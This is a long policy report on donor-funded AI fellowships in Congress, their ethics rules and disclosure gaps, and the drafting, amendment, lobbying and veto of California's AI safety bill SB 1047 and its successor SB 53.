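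Horizon says that it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. When an office hires its fellow, the public pays the salary instead of the donor, and the formal conflict ends. But the donor has still paid for a long trial period that other candidates for the job did not get.

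### What Politico found in 2023

Four of the most important senators on AI legislation had Horizon fellows in October 2023, as *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on AI. Richard Blumenthal had recently unveiled a plan to license advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Pictures showed at least two Horizon fellows at a Senate forum on AI that September, which was closed to journalists and the public. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first cohort, and one of its web pages listed "drafting legislation" among the things fellows would do.

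In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said it was open to applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By the time of the article, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this language.

Zwetsloot answered that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon has a policy of refusing money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to influence specific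 policy outcomes.

Even if all these answers are true, the fellows could still lean the donor's way. An advertisement that mentions catastrophic risk will attract people who worry about it, and a programme that selects purely on merit will take many of them. The refusal policy does little to prevent this, because a donor who wants Congress to have more advisers who take catastrophe seriously does not need to ask for a specific outcome. However, a source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation. A survey of fellows before and after their placements would be more informative than either side's assurances.

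Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked on biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. Senator Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Senator Rounds's office did not respond.

### Which law allows it

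The same article cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and the Examiner repeated this two years later. The statute does not seem to support the claim. Title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the head of a "federal agency" take on an employee of a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years and extend the assignment for up to two more. The definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but does not mention the House, the Senate or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress. The Act is a plausible basis for a placement at the Department of Commerce, but permission for fellowships in Congress comes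 from each chamber's ethics rules.

Neither chamber lets members accept private money or free labour for official work, but both make an exception for fellowships. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* allows fellowships that primarily benefit the fellow's education, and the supervising senator decides whether they do. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) has a similar test and adds that a programme must not give special interests an undue advantage. Horizon's fellows certainly learn how Congress works, but the programme fits the education test awkwardly because Horizon justifies it by arguing that congressional offices need to learn from the fellows.

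Both chambers also restrict what a fellow may work on. The House says a fellow should not have duties that bring any "direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsoring organisation, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one of its examples, the Science Committee may accept a scientist whose employer, a drug company, keeps paying her, provided she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

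The Senate committee's page has two versions of its restriction. The first bars a fellow whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to the funder's interests. The second, in a list of questions and answers on the same page, covers a programme funded by any "outside entity". The difference matters for Horizon because a fellowship with a dozen donors may fall outside the first version, but the second could still stop an AI fellow from working on AI.

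The Senate requires much more disclosure. A supervisor must publicly report who pays a fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* exempts people who normally work less than eight hours a week from this reporting. A fellow who stays more than 60 days and earns above a threshold ($150,160 in 2025) must also file a personal financial disclosure. Horizon's senior fellows would be well above that threshold, while an ordinary fellow's $130,000 base salary is below it.

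Enforcement is weak in both chambers. According to the House manual, House rules technically cannot be enforced against people the House does not employ, so the member has to answer for them. The House has occasionally acted on the use of free labour. In the 1990s, its ethics committee found that Newt Gingrich had used volunteers improperly while putting together a staff to become Speaker.

### Stretton's objection: the funder's issues

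Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where their funder might gain. He described Horizon as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress.

The objection is fairly weak if it concerns the funder's financial interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic but has pledged any returns to his philanthropy. This removes most of his personal motive, though a more valuable Anthropic would still give the philanthropy more to spend. Levine denied that money motivated the donors or their grantees. A fellow's memo could also raise Anthropic's share price only indirectly, and only if strict rules help the leading companies, which is disputed. Stretton's description of the fellows as industry staff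 is therefore misleading.

Donor-funded fellowships create a clear conflict of interest if the funder's interests include the policies it wants. Open Philanthropy paid for AI fellows because it cared about AI policy, and a fellow who helps draft an AI bill is working on the funder's issue. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, which is true, but its largest known donor does.

But a strict ban would end most expert fellowships. A fellow paid by a chemical society could not work on chemicals, and an office would have little reason to want her for anything else. POGO, which places its own fellows in Congress, has tried a compromise. Its fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, its staff may discuss only employment matters with them, and it publishes each fellow's stipend and office. Horizon could similarly let AI fellows work on AI but have them step aside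 from any bill that a major donor, or a group the donor funds, is campaigning for. Horizon would then have to track its donors' positions, which it currently has good reasons to ignore.

### Two other programmes

Stretton's phrase about industry staff better describes a different group of fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress for about 50 years. In autumn 2023 it added six AI fellows with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, traced the idea to Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Mundie suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies that funded the fellows. The fellows were in Senate offices by October.

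The five companies supplied about 35% of the money. AAAS said none of them could influence who became a fellow or where fellows went, and Open Philanthropy said almost exactly the same about Horizon. Horizon gave $150,000 to help start the cohort, and Heinrich and Rounds each took an AAAS fellow in addition to their Horizon fellow.

TechCongress, founded by Travis Moore, a former House aide, set out to avoid this kind of tie. Its first backer was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by late 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money. Moore was also wary of applicants who wanted to work only on AI. TechCongress has not kept entirely to its policy against specialising, because it has advertised an AI Safety Fellowship that pays $190,000 a year.

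| Programme | Subject | Main sources of money | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | AI, biotechnology and other emerging technology | Foundations and donor-advised funds | Over 100 fellows and alumni by 2026 |
| AAAS AI cohort | AI | Five technology companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Six fellows in the Senate in 2023 |
| AAAS main programme | Science and technology | Federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | More than 270 fellows in Congress and agencies in 2023 |
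| TechCongress | Technology in general | Foundations, including Knight and Ford | Nearly 100 fellows in Congress by late 2023 |

The AAAS cohort shows how little the narrower Senate wording prohibits. Its six fellows could work on AI regulation under that wording because no single company paid for most of the cohort, and the five companies together paid for only about a third. Yet all five had a direct commercial stake in that regulation. Anyone who thinks Horizon's fellows have a disqualifying conflict should object at least as strongly to these six.

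TechCongress fellows often do the same work as fellows from the other two programmes. In 2026, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, its fellow with Senator Brian Schatz was working on AI governance and its fellow with Senator Mark Warner on AI and the future of work. TechCongress also placed a fellow with Rounds, whose office has now hosted fellows from all three programmes.

### Skaggs's objection: the hidden source

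David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI companies. He asked readers to imagine that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, was paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

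The evidence that anyone tried to mask anything is weak. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had no nonprofit of his own when the project began, so Open Philanthropy housed it for a trial period, and that the plan had always been to separate. Horizon also publishes a list of its fellows, which counts against the idea.

Skaggs is right, though, that the money is hard to trace. In 2023 Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* now show $30.1 million in grants from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.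 Both manage donor-advised funds, whose donors need not be named in public filings, and Coefficient Giving makes some of its own grants through such funds. The couple therefore supplied at least 39% of the recorded total and may have supplied more than 80%. Outsiders cannot tell whether one couple "primarily" funds the fellows, which is close to the test in the narrower Senate rule.

The Senate's reporting form does not require fellows to disclose who funds the organization that pays them. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* describes an institute for Asian Pacific American politics whose sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. Its fellows correctly reported that the institute paid them and did not have to name its sponsors. A Horizon fellow could likewise comply fully by listing only Horizon.

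Many fellows did not file. POGO compared the Senate's records with the AAAS list of alumni and found that only 30% of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms. For the political scientists' association, the figure was 26% of 89. About 14% of the reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 left out the source of the money. POGO's figures for earlier years are less reliable because it first reported that 27% of forms filed between 1988 and 2016 did not name a source, but later put the figure for the same period at 16%. The House collected no such forms, so nobody could calculate a rate for it.

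### How free labour can change policy without changing minds

When a Senate office says that the senator makes the decisions, it is responding to the suspicion that a fellow might change the senator's mind. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described another kind of influence in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff argued that legislators have more goals than time. A lobbyist who provides research, political intelligence and draft text makes one of those goals less work to pursue, so the legislator gets more done on it.

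Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and prefers to spend 20 of them on AI. A fellow arrives with 40 hours that can go only to AI. If the fellow can work alone, the office may move its own 20 hours to other subjects, and AI still gets 40 hours, twice as much as before. In practice, staff have to check a fellow's drafts and take them to the senator. If each staff hour spent on AI lets the office use two of the fellow's hours, the office has a reason to keep its 20 hours there, and AI gets 60. Hall and Deardorff had this second arrangement in mind when they compared lobbying to a matching grant. In both cases, AI gets more hours without any change in the senator's opinions about it.

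Horizon differs from Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which a lobbyist picks an ally and helps with an aim they share. Horizon's fellows and their hosts pick each other, and the host decides what the fellow works on. A senator who wants lighter rules can assign a fellow to draft them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken Horizon fellows. The donors therefore subsidise work on AI more than they subsidise one side of the argument.

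Funding fellows in particular fields still gives donors some influence over the agenda. An office that could have used an expert on housing or pensions gets one on AI or biotechnology because those experts are free. And if most fellows worry about catastrophe, the subsidy will give that concern more weight, even if every office decides what its fellow works on.

### What fellows have changed in legislation

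The evidence on this is thin. Horizon's supporters mostly track fellows' careers. Founders Pledge drew on interviews with fellows and people in policy for its donor evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. It reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but said it was too early to be confident about the fellowship's effect on careers. It did not estimate the effect on laws.

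Critics have mostly relied on timing. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour controls on chip exports to China. The Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and Banks's office did not respond. Many national security hawks also favour these controls for their own reasons, so Banks could well have introduced the bill without a fellow. A profile on Horizon's own website provides more direct evidence. It credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls", though it does not establish that any provision would have been different without her.

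The best accounts of fellows working on the text of bills come from energy policy. In 2016 a fellow on the Senate energy committee, paid $60,000 by the American Nuclear Society, wrote on the society's blog that he had worked on a large energy bill and several amendments to it. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that ended up in the bill, and it publicly endorsed the bill. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) could not find out which sections he had worked on, and the bill never became law.

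POGO's earlier investigation, *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, quotes a fellow of IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, who worked for Senator Bob Casey in 2014 and 2015. The fellow said he had tried to get parts of Casey's clean-vehicle bill, which closely resembled IEEE-USA's published recommendations, into a highway bill. He had applied for the fellowship because he was worried about climate change. Casey wanted the legislation anyway, and the fellow provided the time to promote it. This largely fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, although one case cannot confirm it.

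A better study would compare the AI bills, amendments and hearing questions from offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with those from offices whose offers fellows turned down. Such offices must exist, since most fellows receive several offers. Both groups wanted help with technology, so comparing them would give better evidence of a fellow's effect than comparing host offices with Congress as a whole.

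### Disclosure, recusal and public money

The simplest remedy is better disclosure. POGO wants the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rules and fellows to file electronically, because people had to visit an office in Washington to read the Senate's forms. Skaggs's complaint calls for a further step, making intermediaries such as Horizon name the donors behind each fellow's salary, including those who give through donor-advised funds. Disclosure would let rival groups and reporters see the subsidy but would not end it.

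Recusal deals with the conflict directly but is harder to design. A broad rule makes the expert useless, and a narrow rule requires knowing what each donor wants. Spreading the cost among many donors makes an office less dependent on any one of them but makes the money harder to trace, and both were true of the AAAS cohort.

The remaining option is for Congress to pay for its own experts. Moore blames much of the shortage on the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that studied scientific questions for members of both parties until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act still lists the office as a federal agency, and Congress never repealed the law that created it, so new funding would be enough to bring it back.

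A revived office would help most with questions that can wait for a long study, but Moore's was more urgent. As an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, he had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill and found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions. He ended up asking a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". An aide in that situation needs an expert colleague nearby. At Horizon's rate of about $150,000 a fellow, including stipends, one expert for each of the 535 members would cost roughly $80 million a year. A few for each relevant committee would cost far less.

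Permanent posts would also reduce turnover. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, points out that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. Moore said two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office had an AAAS fellow, said Wyden wanted more money for permanent staff so that offices would need fewer fellowships.

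Congress has moved from donated staff to public staff before. In 2020 TechCongress started a fellowship to help Congress work digitally, partly to show that a permanent service would be useful, and the House later set up and paid for its own digital service. Committees could do the same for AI expertise by putting the posts they find useful on their own payrolls.

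## Who shaped, backed and defeated California's SB 1047?

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from AI that a donor-funded group had helped to write, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The legislature published each version of the bill, and committee staff listed its supporters and opponents, so outsiders can trace who shaped it more easily than they can for a bill in Congress, where they can rarely tell what a fellow contributed.

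### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to very expensive AI models. Until 2027, it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A state agency could later have updated the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar thresholds, apart from adjustments for inflation. In August 2024, no existing model was large enough to be covered, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement.

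The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have to report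 any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could sue developers for violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation, on top of any damages. Developers could not stop employees from reporting serious risks to the state or punish them for it. The bill also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, to be created if the legislature later agreed to fund it.

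Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that AI developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mostly spelled out what that care involves. But its annual audits and shutdown duty went further.

### Three sponsors with different aims

SB 1047 had three outside sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the fund, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Emergency Pod* that the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested wording for the bill.

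Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, started the process himself, though sponsors often bring a legislator a ready proposal. In 2023 he released a bill of intent that stated his aims without detailed rules, then asked the three groups to help turn it into full legislation.

The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs. Friedman reports in *California's Controversial AI Bill* that Open Philanthropy had given the center about $10 million. Calvin said the center created the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help that a charity could not easily give. His accounts of the order of events differ slightly, but in all of them Wiener's approach came before the Action Fund existed.

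Encode Justice, now called Encode AI, is a youth organisation founded by teenagers. Its best-documented link to the AI-risk donors is a 2025 grant recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a year after the fight over SB 1047.

Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI shared widely, came up with CalCompute, the bill's proposal for cheap computing for academics. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, joked that the group "isn't part of our conspiracy" and described a deal that combined the group's policy goals with those of the AI-safety groups. The deal helps to explain why a bill about mass casualties also included CalCompute.

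### From San Francisco salons to two floor votes

Wiener became interested in AI risk at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future, according to a *New York Times* account quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Astral Codex Ten adds that someone asked its author's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out her pitch on the drive to his office. Wiener was listening to people in his own district, but most of his constituents do not go to AI salons, so the opportunity for influence was unequal even though no money changed hands.

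The sponsors and Wiener's office then drafted the bill in private, and Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions and that the senator was deeply involved in the details.

The early version was much stricter. Under the text in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a dangerous capability. If so, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. The Senate passed an amended bill 32–1 in May.

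The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on June 18. It allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, then let anyone else state their name, affiliation and position (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). The Assembly's judiciary committee used much the same rules on July 2, when Hendrycks testified.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 39 organisations in support, counting the sponsors, and 19 opposed outright. Many supporters were AI-safety groups, such as Redwood Research and student societies at Harvard and MIT. Others had no obvious tie to the donors, including the California council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. Nearly all the opponents were business groups,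 including the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, which have little to do with training AI models. The totals therefore probably overstate the number of independent opinions on both sides.

Over the spring and summer, committees, opponents and one AI company won substantial changes to the bill. The committee analyses describe some of them, and *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Brookings and Kohler, 2024) describes the rest.

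| Provision | Earlier version | Final version | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Certification before training, under penalty of perjury | Reasonable care, with civil liability for lying | California Chamber of Commerce, startups, researchers |
| Models covered | No minimum cost | Over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune | Open-source developers, for the fine-tuning figure |
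| Outside audits | Not mandatory | Every year from 2026 | Assembly privacy committee |
| Shutdown duty | Unclear for models that others had downloaded | Only copies the developer controls | Chamber of Commerce, open-source developers |
| Penalties | Possible for careless safety practices alone | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board and an existing agency | Anthropic |

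The Chamber of Commerce had a strong argument against requiring developers to certify a model as safe before training it. A developer would have to test the model to show that it was safe enough to train, but could not test it without training it. The privacy committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed it. It also made the bill tougher by requiring outside audits from 2028, and a later amendment changed the start date to 2026.

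Anthropic was neutral on the bill and offered to support it in return for certain amendments. The most important amendment limited what the Attorney General could do before any harm occurred. Brookings describes the result as a bar on lawsuits until critical harm is imminent or has happened. The final text was somewhat stronger than that, because it applied that condition to the large civil penalties but not to court orders to stop a violation.

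Anthropic also doubted that California could run a new regulator well. Calvin said that the state's huge budget deficit gave the legislature a second reason to drop the Frontier Model Division. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, complained that the division had disappeared "in name only". The complaint was partly right, since the new board would have approved changes to the computing thresholds, but developers would have sent their compliance statements to the Attorney General.

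The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 on August 28 and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill was milder than it had been in May, but the number of senators voting against it had risen from one to nine.

### Did a donor-funded group write the bill?

Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, made the fullest case against the sponsors. In his Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", a phrase Friedman had already used in the same publication. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that when Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, was shown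 a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), some of which Jaan Tallinn had funded, he replied "EA just doing EA things".

The drafting claim is probably close to the truth for the technical parts of the first version. A state senator's staff would not usually set a threshold of 10^26 operations or define a dangerous capability without expert help, and the Center for AI Safety had the experts. Calvin replied that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Both can be true, since a legislator can control a bill without writing most of it.

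The claim fits the final version of the bill much less well. Economic Security California Action had contributed CalCompute, and the privacy committee had rewritten the definitions of a developer, a shutdown and a critical harm. Anthropic had secured changes that weakened enforcement, which the sponsors had no obvious reason to want. Ball replied that the bill's basic structure had survived these changes, and he was right that it still held developers of the largest models responsible for extreme harms.

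Ball also thought that Wiener had old loyalties to the donors. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, a cause Wiener has championed since at least 2018. California YIMBY, which had received $500,000 of that, sponsored his housing bill SB 10, enacted in 2021. The grants make it likely that Wiener knew and trusted people in this network. They are weak evidence that he adopted the network's view of AI in return, because he already wanted more housing and the donor was funding groups that agreed with him, which is how a legislative subsidy normally works.

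Ball's final complaint was that there was never a real debate in Sacramento. He contrasted it with Washington, where the Senate's AI forums had heard from more than 150 people, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who rejects talk of doom. The comparison is odd because at least one of those forums was closed to journalists and the public, while anyone could read the California bill and attend its hearings. Ball is more persuasive about the early months. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Goldman that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive, which suggests that much of the industry noticed the bill only after it had made considerable progress in the legislature.

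### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks co-founded, announced its public launch in mid-July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. It sold tools for testing and securing AI models. Friedman pointed out that Hendrycks could profit from a compliance market that his own organisation was helping to create.

Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits resembled an accountant's, checking whether a company had done what it said. Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that developers would still need testing tools to produce evidence for an auditor, and that Gray Swan sold them. This was a good answer, because a company can gain from a law that makes its customers do more testing even if it doesn't audit them.

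On July 25 the company published Gray Swan's Statement on SB-1047 and Our Founding Team|Gray Swan (2024).

It took no position on the bill, said its business did not depend on it, and announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". He stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten puts the value of his stake at about $20 million.

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest until he gave up his stake, and he should have dealt with it before he testified on July 2. In his favour, the mandatory audits at the centre of the accusation came from the Assembly's privacy committee, and the earlier text had left them optional. He also gave it up about nine days after the launch, while the bill could still have become law and made the stake more valuable. A wish to see his own ideas become law may have influenced him, as it may anyone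 who sponsors a bill.

### The campaign against the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that risks to national security were a matter for the federal government. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, by early summer every major AI developer was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. That included Anthropic, but membership is limited evidence of opposition because a company may not agree with everything its trade group does. Elon Musk endorsed the bill. His company xAI, which Hendrycks advised, would probably have had to comply with it.

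The bill's loudest opponents were investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm managing $42 billion, set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised a letter from startups. Both presented themselves as defenders of small companies against large AI companies, although both owned stakes in OpenAI.

Like the federal returns, California's lobbying filings combine spending on several bills into one total, so nobody can work out how much the opponents spent on SB 1047. The opponents clearly had far more resources than the sponsors.

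The industry also influenced the bill less publicly. Wiener told Goldman that companies had hired "some excellent lobbyists" who engaged constructively, and that he had accepted some of the amendments industry people suggested. Ng spoke to Wiener by phone but felt that the later changes did not address his concerns.

In August several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, came out against the bill. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements, and that legislators should deal with demonstrable harms such as misinformation and discrimination. The members of Congress could not vote on the state bill, but they belonged to the same party as Governor Newsom.

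Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked the bill in *Fortune*. Li had founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Neither her article nor Pelosi's statement mentioned this, according to an account Astral Codex Ten quotes. Readers needed to know about Li's company for the same reason they needed to know about Gray Swan.

Opponents also misdescribed the bill. Brookings examined four of their claims:

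- **Certainty.** Critics said that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty.
- **Prison.** Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.
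- **The kill switch.** Li argued that the shutdown duty would destroy open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, because developers cannot switch off other people's copies.
- **Small companies.** Li, Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, suggested that the bill would burden startups or new developers. The cost thresholds excluded nearly all of them.

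Li had a better case than the others. Calvin said her claim was false because a June amendment had limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. But Brookings found that the amended text still applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit, and the legislature did not fix the wording until August. Open-source developers also had reason to worry about liability, since a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

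The false claims seem to have influenced the bill. The legislature removed the perjury clause and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misunderstandings contributed to both changes. The changes were defensible, since courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care, but some of the pressure for them came from people who were wrong about what the bill required.

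Wiener made a mistake in the other direction, making his bill sound milder than it was. In his public reply to the two investors, he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected safety and "if a catastrophe then occurs". The June version of the bill also allowed a lawsuit over an imminent threat.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, he accepted that AI needed regulation but objected to a law that applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation. He also complained that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

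Astral Codex Ten did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone, and nobody had asked for it to cover more of them. That is a fair point against his first objection, that the bill covered only the largest models. His second objection, that it ignored how models are used, is more serious, because Ng and others had argued all along that the state should regulate what people do with AI instead of the models. Supporters replied that if a terrorist group adapts a powerful model to make a weapon, a rule for users will not stop it, so the developer is the only party a law can usefully reach.

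The blog suggested that Newsom was repaying wealthy allies. Ron Conway, an investor who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021. This claim relies heavily on anonymous sources who supported the bill. Conway's donation, made three years before the veto, is no better evidence of a bargain than Open Philanthropy's housing grants are in Wiener's case.

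### How open was the contest?

The fight over SB 1047 was close to an open contest from February to August. Opponents could read each version, testify for as long as supporters did, and see the votes. They used these opportunities to change most of the provisions they disliked. Ball and Calvin also debated the bill at length on the same podcast. Sponsoring a bill in the California legislature would have been a poor way for the donors to get a law passed without the public noticing.

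The early drafting was private, as it is for most bills. The sponsors had months to choose the bill's basic approach before opponents saw any text, and that approach survived every amendment. The critics therefore have a point about who sets the agenda. Wiener might have written an AI bill without the Center for AI Safety, but it would probably have been different.

The final stage was also private, and at that point secrecy helped the opponents more. Newsom had a month to decide, and there was no hearing where each side could learn and answer what the other had told him. But he had to publish his reasons, and voters could hold him responsible. The legislature could have overridden his veto with two-thirds of each chamber. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

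The privacy committee's analysis left out who funded groups on both sides. It named the three sponsors on its second page but not their funders, and it listed TechNet and the Chamber of Progress without naming the companies behind them.

### SB 53, the narrower law that followed

After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group to propose rules for the most advanced models. Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, summarises the report's approach as "trust, but verify". The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener used its recommendations for a new one, SB 53.

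Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored the new bill, SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another AI-safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute, but it creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes.

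The industry won further concessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress still opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted more amendments. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0, and Newsom signed the final one in September 2025.

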